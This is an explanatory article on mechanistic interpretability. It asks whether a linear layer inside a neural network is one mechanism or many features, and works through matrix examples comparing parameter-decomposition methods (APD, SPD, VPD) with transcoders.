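# Is a linear map inside a neural network one mechanism or many features?

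## The question and the ideas it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. The usual first step is to split the network into parts that a person can study one at a time. The obvious parts are components such as neurons and layers, but Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that the steps of a network's computation do not generally line up with them. Researchers have therefore built methods that search for better parts automatically.

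These methods give different answers even for an operation as simple as copying. Suppose a hidden layer receives a list of numbers and passes it on unchanged. We can describe the layer as copying the list. But the list carries information about the input, so it is equally true that the layer passes on "cat" when the text is about a cat, "car" when the text is about a car, and so on for thousands of other properties. Both descriptions predict the same output. Braun and colleagues raised the problem for a slightly more general layer, which applies a fixed linear map to a language model's hidden vectors. They argued that their own method would find one part there, while a rival kind of method could keep finding more.

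### Matrices, rank and outer products

Most of a network's parameters sit in weight matrices, which are grids of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A layer takes in a vector x (a list of numbers) and multiplies it by its matrix W. Here is a small one:

```
W = | 2  1 |      x = | 1 |      Wx = | 2·1 + 1·2 | = | 4 |
    | 0  3 |          | 2 |           | 0·1 + 3·2 |   | 6 |
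```

An operation of this kind, which uses only a fixed matrix, is a linear map. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. Networks also contain nonlinear steps, which break at least the rule about sums. The most common nonlinear step in small experiments is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A copying layer is the linear map whose matrix is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

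The simplest matrices are outer products. Take two vectors u and v and fill a grid so that the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. For u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 2) this gives:

```
u vᵀ = | 2  4 |
       | 1  2 |
```

Multiplying this matrix by any x gives u scaled by the dot product of v with x, which here is x₁ + 2x₂. An input perpendicular to v, such as (2, −1), gives the zero vector. Such a matrix is therefore commonly described as reading one direction, v, and writing one direction, u. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) bases its account of a network's weights on this description and adds to u and v a function that marks the inputs on which that piece of the weights takes part in the computation.

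The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that it passes on. An outer product has rank one. The matrix W above has rank two, and a matrix of rank r is always a sum of r rank-one matrices and never of fewer. The trouble is that the sum is not unique. Here are two ways of splitting W:

```
| 2  1 |  =  | 2  0 |  +  | 0  1 |        (by columns)
| 0  3 |     | 0  0 |     | 0  3 |

| 2  1 |  =  | 2  1 |  +  | 0  0 |        (by rows)
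| 0  3 |     | 0  0 |     | 0  3 |
```

Both splits are exact, and there are infinitely many others, including splits into three, ten or a thousand pieces. The identity matrix can be split along any full set of perpendicular directions of length one. Each piece reads one direction and writes it straight back, and the pieces add up to the identity. So the weights of a copying layer give no reason to prefer one such set over another. Any reason to give "cat" its own piece has to come from the data or the rest of the network.

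### Features and superposition

The numbers that a layer holds while it processes a particular input are its activations. Weights are the same for every input, and activations change with each one. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In the standard model each feature i has a direction wᵢ and, on a given input, a value fᵢ, and the hidden vector is the weighted sum

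```
h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d
```

Features are sparse when most of these values are zero on any one input. Sparsity is a reasonable assumption for language, since most sentences do not mention any particular thing, such as a dog.

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more features than that has to let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a bit of every overlapping feature that is present. The smallest case puts two features into a single number by giving one the direction +1 and the other −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. If the values are never negative and only one feature is present, the sign of h shows which one it is, and ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover both values correctly. If both are present,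 they partly cancel and the readout is wrong, but this is rare when features are sparse. Shi and colleagues report that, for two features in one dimension, the fraction of variance a ReLU readout leaves unexplained approaches zero as the features become sparser, while every linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.

The copying puzzle matters because of superposition. A layer a thousand numbers wide has rank one thousand, but with superposition it may carry many thousands of features, so counting one piece per feature could give many more pieces than counting one per dimension. Without superposition, the layer could carry at most a thousand features, and the two counts would be about the same.

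Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. If any function of the input may count, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". Restricting features to properties that people can interpret excludes concepts that people do not yet have. Braun and colleagues suggest defining features as the properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms, where a mechanism is a step in the network's algorithm. On that definition, a layer that always copies its whole input does nothing to separate "cat" from "car". Those two would count as features because of mechanisms elsewhere in the network that respond to one and not the other.

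### Ablation

Researchers test whether a network needs a part on some input by removing the part and checking whether the output changes. This is called ablation. It can also be partial; for example, researchers can multiply a piece of the weights by 0.3 instead of removing it. Below, a part is "active" on an input if ablating it changes the output. *Paper Summary*, the research company Goodfire's account of its own work, uses the fact that Paris is the capital of France as an example. A language model may store this fact somewhere in its weights, and removing it should not harm the output on a prompt unrelated to France.

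Both splits of W are exact, but ablation can distinguish between them. Suppose that the data contain only inputs with a single nonzero entry. On x = (0, 1), the first column piece is multiplied by zero, so only the second is active. In the row split both pieces are active, because one produces the 1 in the output (1, 3) and the other produces the 3. On x = (1, 0) each split needs just one piece. The column split therefore needs fewer active pieces across these data. A piece can also be inactive because a later step discards its output, for example when a ReLU would output zero with or without it.

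The test should require the output to stay the same when the inactive parts are removed in any combination and to any degree. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call this requirement mechanistic faithfulness. Removing all the inactive parts together is too weak a test, as a counterexample from Braun and colleagues shows. Their decomposition consists of a large set of specialist networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks but built without regard to how the original works, plus a correction term equal to the original weights minus the sum of the specialists. The parts add up to the original weights, and a single specialist suffices for each task, yet the decomposition contains no information about the original's inner workings. It should fail the stricter test, because switching on some of the other specialists without the correction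 term should change the output. Under the stricter test, two parts that cancel each other both count as active, since removing only one changes the output.

### Two families of method

One family of methods decomposes activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder is a wide, sparse substitute for a layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input. The units of both go by the name of latents, and researchers often read one latent as one feature. (Shi and colleagues count four families of feature-recovery method in all, with autoencoders and transcoders in separate ones. Another of the four consists of probes, which test for a property that the researcher has named beforehand and so cannot settle how many parts there are.)

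The other family decomposes the weights. Its three main methods are Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, January 2025), Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD, April 2026). *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) adapts the approach to a chosen subset of the data. It describes the aim as recovering the algorithms a network implements, rather than labelling its internal representations.

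The main argument for decomposing weights is that any combination of pieces of the original weights is a setting the original architecture could have had. A transcoder is a different and usually much wider network, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it may implement computations the original architecture could not represent. Weight decomposition has this advantage, but it assumes that a network's mechanisms add together in its weights. Braun and colleagues call this parameter linearity and treat whether it holds in realistic networks as an empirical question. Bushnaq and colleagues add that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist at all outside toy models.

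### Three requirements and the shortest description

A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate. It is also very long, and it lumps together computations that have nothing to do with each other. To say what is wrong with it, Braun and colleagues appeal to the principle of minimum description length, on which the best description of some data is the shortest one. They ask three things of a decomposition:

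- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original network's weights.
- Minimality: as few parts as possible suffice to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.
- Simplicity: each part involves as little computational machinery as possible, which in practice means low rank and few layers.

Minimality is connected to description length because having fewer active parts makes the description shorter. Suppose there are C parts, all of rank one, and we want to record which were active on an input and how strongly, using α bits for each strength. Recording a strength for every part takes Cα bits. Listing only the k active parts takes log₂C bits to identify each one and α bits for its strength, or k(log₂C + α) bits in total. With C = 1,024, α = 8 and three active parts, the list takes 54 bits, compared with 8,192 for recording every strength.

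Now suppose that two of the rank-one pieces are always active together. Listed separately they cost 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits. Registered as one part of rank two, they need one index and two strengths, which comes to 26. The general cost of describing an input is therefore the sum, over its active parts, of

```
log₂C + α × (rank of the part, added up over all weight matrices)
```

The first term penalises the number of active parts and the second penalises their total rank, so one formula covers both minimality and simplicity. Faithfulness has a separate term, to make sure that the parts still describe the original network.

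The formula applies directly to a layer that copies ten numbers, with the same C and α. If every input uses all ten directions, ten separate pieces take 180 bits per input and a single part of rank ten takes 90. If each input uses only one direction, the separate pieces take 18 bits and the single part still takes 90. So the shortest description of the same matrix is "one copy operation" in the first case and "ten small ones" in the second.

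In between, the answer depends on α. Suppose two pieces are active together on a fraction b of inputs and exactly one of them is active on a fraction s. Merging them saves b·log₂C bits on average and adds s·α, so with C fixed, it saves bits overall when b/s is greater than α/log₂C, which is 0.8 with the numbers above. Braun and colleagues therefore describe α as a setting for the resolution of the decomposition. At α = 0 everything merges back into the whole network, and as α grows without limit all the parts become rank one. But if two pieces are never active apart, s is zero and merging them saves bits at every finite α, so whether they count as one mechanism doesn't depend on the choice of α. This would be the case for a true copying layer, with every direction in use on every input.

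The formula is an ideal. Gradient descent cannot work directly with a count of parts or a rank, so the actual methods train on smoother substitutes. Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for the goal, which is a short description of the computation.

### Components and subcomponents

A parameter component is a proposed mechanism, written as a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. It can have any rank and span several layers. APD trains these vectors directly, which requires a lot of memory because each vector takes up as much as the original network.

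*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to a unit that needs less computation, the subcomponent. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece u vᵀ of a single weight matrix, and can be treated as a full parameter vector that is zero everywhere else. Unlike singular value decomposition, SPD can split a matrix into more pieces than its rank, so each feature in superposition can have its own subcomponent. Subcomponents that tend to be active together are then grouped into components. In the SPD experiments, the right groups were easy to see because the toy models' mechanisms were known in advance. VPD includes an explicit clustering procedure, though its analyses seldom needed it.

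The distinction matters for counting mechanisms. A method whose basic unit has rank one must return at least ten units for a layer that copies ten numbers. Those ten subcomponents could still be one mechanism, and we can tell whether they are by looking at when each is active.

### What counts as one and what counts as many

In the cases that follow, a result counts as "one mechanism" if the parts that a method finds for a linear map are all active whenever the network uses the map, and together form one component with the same rank as the map. This holds even if the individual directions look arbitrary, which they may well be, as the identity matrix showed.

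A result counts as "many features" if each part is active only when its own feature is present in the input. The number of parts then depends on the number of features, and under superposition there are more parts than the map's rank.

The two descriptions can be compatible. Braun and colleagues think of components as steps in an algorithm rather than as representations of properties of the input, and a network could carry ten thousand features through one copying step. The descriptions conflict when someone presents a list of features as a list of the steps.

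With some methods, the number of parts found depends on how many the method has room for, rather than on the map's rank or the number of features. A transcoder with a larger dictionary may divide "cat" into several narrower latents, then divide those again when the dictionary grows further. This is called feature splitting, and researchers can detect it by changing the dictionary size and checking whether the number of parts changes with it.

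## A two-by-two matrix that carries three features

We can work through the copying puzzle by hand with a matrix of four numbers. The layer below multiplies every input by five, and its inputs carry three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in the plane:

```
M = | 5  0 |      v₁ = (1, 0)
    | 0  5 |      v₂ = (−0.5,  0.866)
                  v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)
```

Stefan Heimersheim, who developed APD with Braun and colleagues, proposed this example, in which the natural parts do not add up to the weights. We assume for now that each input contains exactly one feature at strength 1, so the layer receives v₁, v₂ or v₃ and multiplies it by 5.

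### One piece per feature

The natural piece for feature i is 5vᵢvᵢᵀ, which reads the feature's direction and writes it back at five times the strength.

```
5v₁v₁ᵀ = | 5  0 |    5v₂v₂ᵀ = |  1.25  −2.17 |    5v₃v₃ᵀ = | 1.25  2.17 |
         | 0  0 |             | −2.17   3.75 |             | 2.17  3.75 |

sum    = | 7.5  0   |
         | 0    7.5 |
```

The sum should have been 5 times the identity, but it is 7.5 times. When the input is v₁, the first piece returns 5v₁, which is already the right answer. But v₂ and v₃ each have a dot product of −0.5 with v₁, so their pieces return −2.5v₂ and −2.5v₃, which add up to the extra 2.5v₁.

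We could still get the right output by switching off the second and third pieces whenever feature one is present. *Weights Read and Write Features* writes the output of a decomposed layer in a form that has room for such switches:

```
output = g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + g₃(v₃·x)u₃
```

Here g lists the causal importance of each piece, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the input and is higher the less the piece can be ablated without changing the output. With g = (1, 0, 0) on the input v₁, the full-strength pieces give exactly 5v₁. But the real layer is one fixed matrix with no switches to turn pieces on and off, so the switches would be performing a function that the network performs some other way.

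The ablation test is meant to catch this. In SPD, a piece with causal importance g may be multiplied by any number between g and 1, and the output has to stay the same. On v₁, leaving the two "unimportant" pieces fully on gives 7.5v₁, so the decomposition fails. Asked about learned masks, a researcher who helped develop APD at Apollo Research said that under a test this strict, the masks can't do any useful computation of their own.

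Adding a fourth piece, −2.5 times the identity, to correct the sum doesn't help either. VPD allows a leftover term like this, equal to the original matrix minus all the pieces, but requires that it can be ablated on every input. With the first piece on and the input v₁, adding only the leftover gives 2.5v₁, and adding only the other two pieces gives 7.5v₁, instead of the correct 5v₁. VPD uses gradient ascent to look for the most damaging combination of ablations, and it would easily find a damaging one in this example.

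Bushnaq and colleagues argue in their work on VPD that combinations the network never runs matter because explanations of single inputs should remain true when we put them together. Suppose we explain what the layer does to v₁ by 5v₁v₁ᵀ and what it does to v₂ by 5v₂v₂ᵀ. Each explanation works alone, but adding either one makes the other's output wrong. On v₁, a layer containing both pieces returns (6.25, −2.17) instead of (5, 0).

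### Scaling the pieces to fit

The sum is 1.5 times M, so we can multiply every piece by two thirds to correct it. (The derivations from here to the discussion of weight linearity are original working, not published results.) The scaled pieces, 3.33vᵢvᵢᵀ, add up to M exactly. On v₁, however, the matching piece returns only 3.33v₁ of the required 5v₁, and the pieces for the two absent features supply the other 1.67v₁. If we remove only the second piece, the output for v₁ becomes (4.17, 1.44), which has the wrong direction and length.

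So all three pieces are active on every input, and none of them is specific to a feature any more. With the code lengths used earlier (10 bits to name a part, 8 for each strength), describing them takes 54 bits per input. The matrix M left whole is one component of rank two and takes 26 bits.

The same thing happens with more features and more dimensions. We can call n features of length one in d dimensions evenly spread if the matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ add up to a multiple of the identity. Each vᵢvᵢᵀ has trace 1 (the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries) and the identity has trace d, so the multiple must be n/d. To make the pieces add up to the identity itself, we have to scale each one by d/n, and the piece that matches a feature then returns only d/n of its signal.

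| Features | Dimensions | Sum of full-strength pieces, relative to the matrix | Share returned by the matching piece after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | all |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | two thirds |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | two fifths |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | a quarter |

Changing the directions the pieces read along can't raise the average share of the correct output that they return on their own features. Suppose piece i still writes in the direction of its own feature but reads along any vector rᵢ, so that it equals 5vᵢrᵢᵀ. On its own feature it returns a share rᵢ·vᵢ of the correct output, and its trace is five times that share. The pieces have to add up to 5 times the identity, whose trace is 5d, so the n shares must add up to d and their average is always d/n. We can give some features a larger share only by giving others a smaller one.

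### When a matrix does split by feature

In a clean split, piece i returns the whole output on its own feature and zero on every other feature. It returns zero on vⱼ only if rᵢ is perpendicular to vⱼ. In the three-feature example, r₁ would have to be perpendicular to both v₂ and v₃. Those two vectors span the plane, so r₁ would have to be the zero vector, and piece 1 would return zero on every input, including v₁.

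In general, M can be split into one piece per feature, each ignoring the other features, exactly when the feature directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If they are dependent, say vₖ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … over the other features, then a reading vector rₖ perpendicular to all the others is also perpendicular to vₖ, so piece k returns zero on its own feature. If they are independent, each feature has a reading vector rᵢ that is perpendicular to the other features and satisfies rᵢ·vᵢ = 1. The pieces are then Mvᵢrᵢᵀ, and any part of M that acts outside the span of the features goes into a leftover that returns zero on all the data. For any matrix that sends none of the features to zero, whether the split exists depends only on the input directions, so the condition is the same for a rotation as for a copy.

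Independent features need not be perpendicular. If we drop feature three and keep v₁ and v₂ where they were, M splits as follows:

```
| 5  0 |  =  | 5  2.89 |  +  | 0  −2.89 |
| 0  5 |     | 0  0    |     | 0   5    |
```

The first piece returns 5v₁ on v₁ and zero on v₂, and the second does the reverse. The matrix is the same as before, but it now has one piece per feature because the data changed.

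When we put feature three back, the same two pieces still add up to M, and since v₃ = −v₁ − v₂, an input of v₃ needs both. If the three features are equally common, the pair takes (18 + 18 + 36)/3 = 24 bits per input on average, slightly less than the 26 bits for M left whole. So with these code lengths the shortest description has two parts, neither of which belongs to feature three. With five evenly spread features the pair takes 28.8 bits, so the single component is shorter. The three-feature case is therefore borderline between one part and two, but no setting splits M into three parts.

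### A ReLU after the matrix

Everything so far concerned the output of the matrix itself. But a piece that responds to the wrong feature does no harm if a later step discards its output. Suppose a different matrix reads the three features out of the plane into three separate units, each followed by a ReLU:

```
R = |  5     0    |
    | −2.5   4.33 |
    | −2.5  −4.33 |
```

Row i of R is 5vᵢ. On v₁ the three units receive 5, −2.5 and −2.5, and the ReLU turns these into 5, 0 and 0. We can now split R into its three rows, which add up to R exactly. On v₁ we can remove the second and third rows in any combination and to any degree without changing the output, because those two units still receive values between −2.5 and 0, which the ReLU turns into zero. R therefore splits cleanly into three parts, even though it has rank two and its input features are linearly dependent.

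A ReLU of this kind would not fix the rescaled pieces of M. It can remove an unwanted contribution, but the matching piece outputs 3.33 where the network outputs 5, and the ReLU leaves 3.33 unchanged. Row pieces avoid this problem because each row writes to its own unit, so the signal doesn't have to be split between them.

With more features, the match between pieces and features becomes approximate. Suppose five features lie in the plane, 72 degrees apart. On v₁ the readings, before any scaling, are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A plain ReLU would let both 0.31s through. The network can remove them by, for example, scaling the readings up by 1.45 and then subtracting a threshold of 0.45, which leaves exactly 1 in the right unit. But if features one and three are present together, the unit for feature two reads 0.45 and all the others read zero. This output is wrong, and a row piece is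 active without its feature. Such collisions are rare if the features are sparse.

Braun and colleagues rely on the same effect in a trained toy model. They expect that when only one feature is present, one column of the weight matrix can replace the whole matrix with almost no change in the output, because the interference from absent features should be small and fall below the learned threshold.

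Larger networks raise the question of how strict the ablation test should be. Each unused piece may interfere only slightly, but an adversary who chooses the ablations can leave on exactly those pieces whose errors point in the same direction. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which requiring complete robustness would exclude a decomposition they regard as valid. They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it against the ablations a researcher would realistically perform, on the inputs the researcher cares about.

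### An identity matrix that splits into features

By the condition above, an identity matrix should split into many features whenever its input features are independent, even though it only copies its input. Suppose d perpendicular features pass through a d-by-d identity matrix, one feature per input. The reading vectors vᵢ are then the features themselves, and the pieces vᵢvᵢᵀ add up to the identity. On each input, the piece for the feature present returns it in full, while the other pieces return zero and can be ablated without changing the output.

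Suppose there are ten features, each present independently with probability p. With the same code lengths, describing the separate pieces takes an average of 180p bits per input, while describing a single component takes about 90 bits unless p is very small. The separate pieces therefore have the shorter description when p is below about one half.

Knowing that a matrix only copies its input, or that it carries many features, therefore isn't enough to determine how many pieces it has. If the features in an identity matrix are sparse and perpendicular, each gets its own piece. If the features outnumber the dimensions and no nonlinear step intervenes, they can't each have their own piece. SPD's results on a trained network agree with the second case. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix that carried 40 features in ten dimensions, and SPD returned ten subcomponents for it.

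### Do mechanisms add up to the weights?

Heimersheim used his example to question parameter linearity (he called it weight linearity), the assumption that a network's mechanisms add together in its weights. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* still uses this assumption, and the first of the four requirements it lists is that the pieces sum to the original weights.

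He considered the assumption crucial and unusual. A transcoder might describe a matrix of 768 by 3,072 numbers with 24,576 latents, whose directions would together be much larger than the original matrix. He warned against reading much into this comparison, since a transcoder also adds nonlinear steps. He also thought that the existing evidence came from networks that were too easy to divide up. In one of the APD tests, Braun and colleagues built a network by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, with ten separate neurons for each. Dividing up the weights of such a network is trivial in principle, but APD found only a roughly correct division, in a run that Braun and colleagues describe as cherry-picked.

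His main intuition against weight linearity concerns neurons that receive several inputs. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 0.5 when a = 1 and b = 0.5. Removing the weight on either input makes the output zero. The 0.5 can't be divided into a part due to a and a part due to b, because each input shifts the threshold that the other has to clear. This is harmless if both mechanisms count as active whenever both inputs are present. It is more worrying under superposition, where a neuron receives small inputs from many absent features, and ablating their pieces could shift the threshold for the feature that is present.

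However, there are theoretical constructions for computing in superposition, which fit more computations into a network than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues point out that these do satisfy the assumption, with errors about as large as the noise superposition already causes. They also report that it holds approximately in all the toy networks they studied. Heimersheim found the constructions encouraging, but he knew of no trained network shown to work like them and left the question open.

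A critic of SPD went further and argued that the parts *should* add up to more than the weights. In superposition, the same weights serve several computations at once, so counting each computation in full must count some weights more than once. On this view, because SPD forces the parts to sum to the weights, it can only break a matrix into an exact basis, if the features are few enough, or return the entire linear map, which tells us nothing. The three-feature example fits this description very well, with 7.5 in place of 5.

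Lucius Bushnaq, the lead author of the SPD paper, replied that the critic had left out the nonlinearities. SPD returns one linear map if the network only uses the matrix to apply one linear map. If a nonlinear step follows and is not always switched on, SPD will usually find many subcomponents. For example, M and R carry the same three features, but only R splits into three. He added that in the known constructions the weights of the separate circuits sum to the weights of the network, and that he had been unable to devise a general scheme in which they don't.

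He also distinguished between features and circuits. Activations can hold more features than they have dimensions, but a network can't have more circuits than weights. Apollo Research had made a similar argument for APD: features may outnumber the dimensions of activation space, but mechanisms can't outnumber those of parameter space, so requiring the parts to add up shouldn't limit the method much. This upper limit is sound, but the three-piece split of M is excluded because the features are linearly dependent when they enter the matrix. The split is within the limit, since a two-by-two matrix has four weights. Splitting a ten-by-ten matrix into 40 features is also within the limit, since it has a hundred weights, and is excluded for the same reason.

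Another of Bushnaq's arguments is closer to the point. An intervention on the decomposition, such as ablating one part, ought to correspond to some change in the original network's weights. He called this mechanistic faithfulness, although it is looser than the requirement that now goes by that name. It doesn't ask the parts to add up. For three mechanisms A, B and C, it asks only that there be some setting of the weights that runs A and B without C, another that runs A alone, and so on. Weight linearity asks in addition that

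```
θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C
```

where θ stands for the weights that run the mechanisms named. Heimersheim accepted the distinction, and it matters for anyone who doubts weight linearity but still wants a decomposition tied to the original network.

The three-feature split fails even the looser requirement. Suppose a two-by-two matrix switched off feature one and left the others alone, sending v₂ to 5v₂ and v₃ to 5v₃. Since v₁ = −(v₂ + v₃), the matrix would have to send v₁ to −(5v₂ + 5v₃), which is 5v₁ rather than zero, so no setting of the four weights can switch off one feature by itself. Heimersheim agreed that M should count as a single component. His example is therefore a counterexample to weight linearity only if every feature must have its own mechanism, and the question about realistic networks needs other evidence.

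### Counting the bits

Bushnaq's remaining argument is about information. If the plane held 10⁸ feature directions instead of three, M would still have only four entries, which take 32 bits at 8 bits per number. A rank-one piece of a two-by-two matrix has three free numbers and takes 24 bits, so a list of 10⁸ pieces would take 2.4 billion bits, or 300 megabytes. Nearly all of that information must have come from somewhere other than the matrix.

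Treating M as a single component is simpler even if we already have a dictionary of the 10⁸ directions, perhaps because the rest of the network needs one. We could then generate the pieces from the dictionary with the short rule "multiply each of these directions by five" instead of describing them again, but "multiply everything by five" is shorter and gives the same output. The list of pieces doesn't save bits on individual inputs either. Even if one piece were enough for each input, it would take about 27 bits to identify it among 10⁸ and another 8 to give its strength. M as a single component doesn't have to be identified, and its two strengths take 16 bits.

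The argument depends on whether we want a short description of the weights or of the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues say the second is the goal of dictionary methods. If we want to record which of 10⁸ things the input was about, we need a 27-bit name to identify it, but that name isn't information about M.

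## A linear layer described by a transcoder

A transcoder can give each of the three features in M a part of its own, which no split of the matrix can do. This is possible because a transcoder is a substitute for the layer, with a nonlinear step that the layer lacks. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two equations:

```
z(x)  = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
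TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec
```

Here x is the layer's input and z(x) lists the activations of the latents. Each latent has an encoder vector (its row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a decoder vector (its column of W_dec). The output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a fixed vector b_dec.

Training minimises the average over the data of

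```
‖target(x) − TC(x)‖²  +  λ × (sum of the activations in z(x))
```

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is the sparsity loss, weighted by λ. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to replace MLPs, which are blocks of a language model with two weight matrices and a nonlinear step between them. For a linear layer, the target is Mx. Neither term contains the layer's weights, so the latents have to reproduce the layer's outputs but don't have to add up to its matrix.

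For M, we can set the encoder vectors to v₁, v₂ and v₃, the decoder vectors to 5v₁, 5v₂ and 5v₃, and the biases to zero. The encoder is R divided by five, so when a single feature is present, the ReLU again leaves only the matching unit active, and the output on v₁ is exactly 5v₁. When two features are present, the transcoder's output is wrong. The layer sends v₁ + v₂ to (2.5, 4.33), but the first two latents each have an activation of 0.5, so the transcoder returns (1.25, 2.17), half the correct output. If the features rarely occur together, this error adds little to the loss.

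Braun and colleagues point out that transcoders and APD remove interference differently. A transcoder uses a threshold to stop overlapping latents from contributing to the output. APD has no such threshold and has to identify which components had a causal effect on the output.

### Inputs on a circle

Braun and colleagues use their thought experiment about a linear layer to explain feature splitting. A transcoder could keep lowering its losses by learning ever finer latents, each active on fewer inputs. APD's losses would be lowest with a single component, because adding more would stop the components from summing to the weights.

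We can check the first half of this in two dimensions, using original calculations rather than published results. Let the layer be the two-by-two identity matrix, with inputs spread evenly around a circle of radius one. For simplicity, let the sparsity loss be λ times the number of active latents. Shi and colleagues describe a design, JumpReLU, that penalises this number directly. A JumpReLU latent outputs its reading unchanged if the reading is above a threshold, and zero otherwise.

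Suppose a transcoder has K latents at equal angles around the circle. Each latent uses its own unit vector as both encoder and decoder, and the thresholds are set so that only the latent nearest to the input is active. If the input is at an angle φ from that latent, the latent's activation is cos φ and the part of the input left out has length sin φ. Since φ is at most π/K, the largest error is sin(π/K).

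A transcoder could instead have four latents pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with plain ReLUs and no biases. The input (0.6, −0.8) activates the first at 0.6 and the fourth at 0.8, and the output is (0.6, −0.8) again. The output equals the input in every case, with at most two latents active.

| Latents | Active at once | Worst error | Average squared error | Loss at λ = 0.01 | Loss at λ = 0.001 |
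|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | up to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0020 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.0498 | 0.0598 | 0.0508 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0032 | 0.0132 | 0.0042 |
| 128 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 | 0.0012 |

Without a sparsity loss, using more than four latents would have no benefit. At λ = 0.01, taking turns gives a lower loss than the exact solution once there are at least 19 latents, and at λ = 0.001 it takes 58. Such a threshold exists for every positive λ, because the average squared error falls roughly as (π/K)²/3 while the reduction in sparsity loss from having one fewer active latent stays the same. Beyond the threshold, each further latent lowers the loss a little more, so there is no best K, and the number of latents depends on how many the transcoder has room for.

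Two latents are enough for an exact copy. Their activations can be x₁ + 1 and x₂ + 1, which are never negative on the circle, and b_dec can cancel the added constants. The number of latents then equals the map's rank. But if the sparsity loss sums the activations, as in the original equation, the sum averages 2 for this solution, compared with 1.27 for the four latents and at most 1 for latents that activate one at a time. This loss is therefore also lower for the larger dictionaries.

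Latents can split much further in more dimensions. Halving the error on a circle takes twice as many latents, but on a sphere in d dimensions it takes about 2^(d−1) times as many, or 512 times as many in ten dimensions. If the inputs filled a layer a thousand numbers wide, no dictionary of practical size would come close to the end of the splitting. But the thought experiment depends on the inputs varying in this way. If they take only three values, as in the example with M, three latents with one active at a time reproduce the outputs exactly, and adding a fourth doesn't help.

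The second half of the thought experiment also holds on the circle. The 32 latents, treated as pieces of a weight matrix, would add up to 16 times the identity, so a weight decomposition can't use them. The identity splits exactly into two perpendicular pieces, but almost every input needs both, so they form a single component of rank two.

Duplicates also affect the sparsity penalties differently, as Bushnaq and colleagues explain in the SPD paper for penalties that raise each value to a power greater than one. Suppose the penalty squares its values. A latent with activation 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but two copies with activations of 0.5 add 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and ten copies sharing the activation equally add 0.1. In SPD, splitting a subcomponent in two raises the penalty from about 1 to about 2, because the network still needs both halves and each keeps a causal importance of about 1.

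### Close outputs from a different map

The 128 latents on the circle reproduce every output to within 0.025, but they respond differently from the layer to small changes in the input. If we move the input a short way around the circle, the layer's output moves with it, while the transcoder's output keeps the same direction until the next latent activates in place of the current one, and then it jumps.

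The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how small changes in the input change the output. For a linear layer, it is the layer's own matrix, whatever the input. For a transcoder, it is the sum of the outer products of each active latent's decoder and encoder vectors, so its rank can't exceed the number of active latents. We can compare two Jacobians by flattening each into a vector and taking the cosine of the angle between them. With one latent active on the circle, the cosine with the identity is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and a larger dictionary doesn't improve it. With k active latents and an identity matrix in d dimensions, the cosine is at most √(k/d), which is about 0.25 for 64 latents in 1,000 dimensions.

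*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) makes this comparison for MLPs in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. At one layer, the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The latents that closely matched a single MLP neuron gave the same figure on their own, while the remaining latents gave only about 0.05. An MLP's Jacobian isn't an identity matrix, so the limit above doesn't apply to it directly. Still, the result shows that most latents in a trained transcoder can help reproduce the layer's outputs without matching how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

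### Splitting in trained dictionaries

Trained dictionaries do split features, although not every extra latent comes from splitting. The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where the true number of features is known. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Makelov and others on data from two round clouds of points in a hundred dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The data contained only two features, so the extra latents can't have been new ones.

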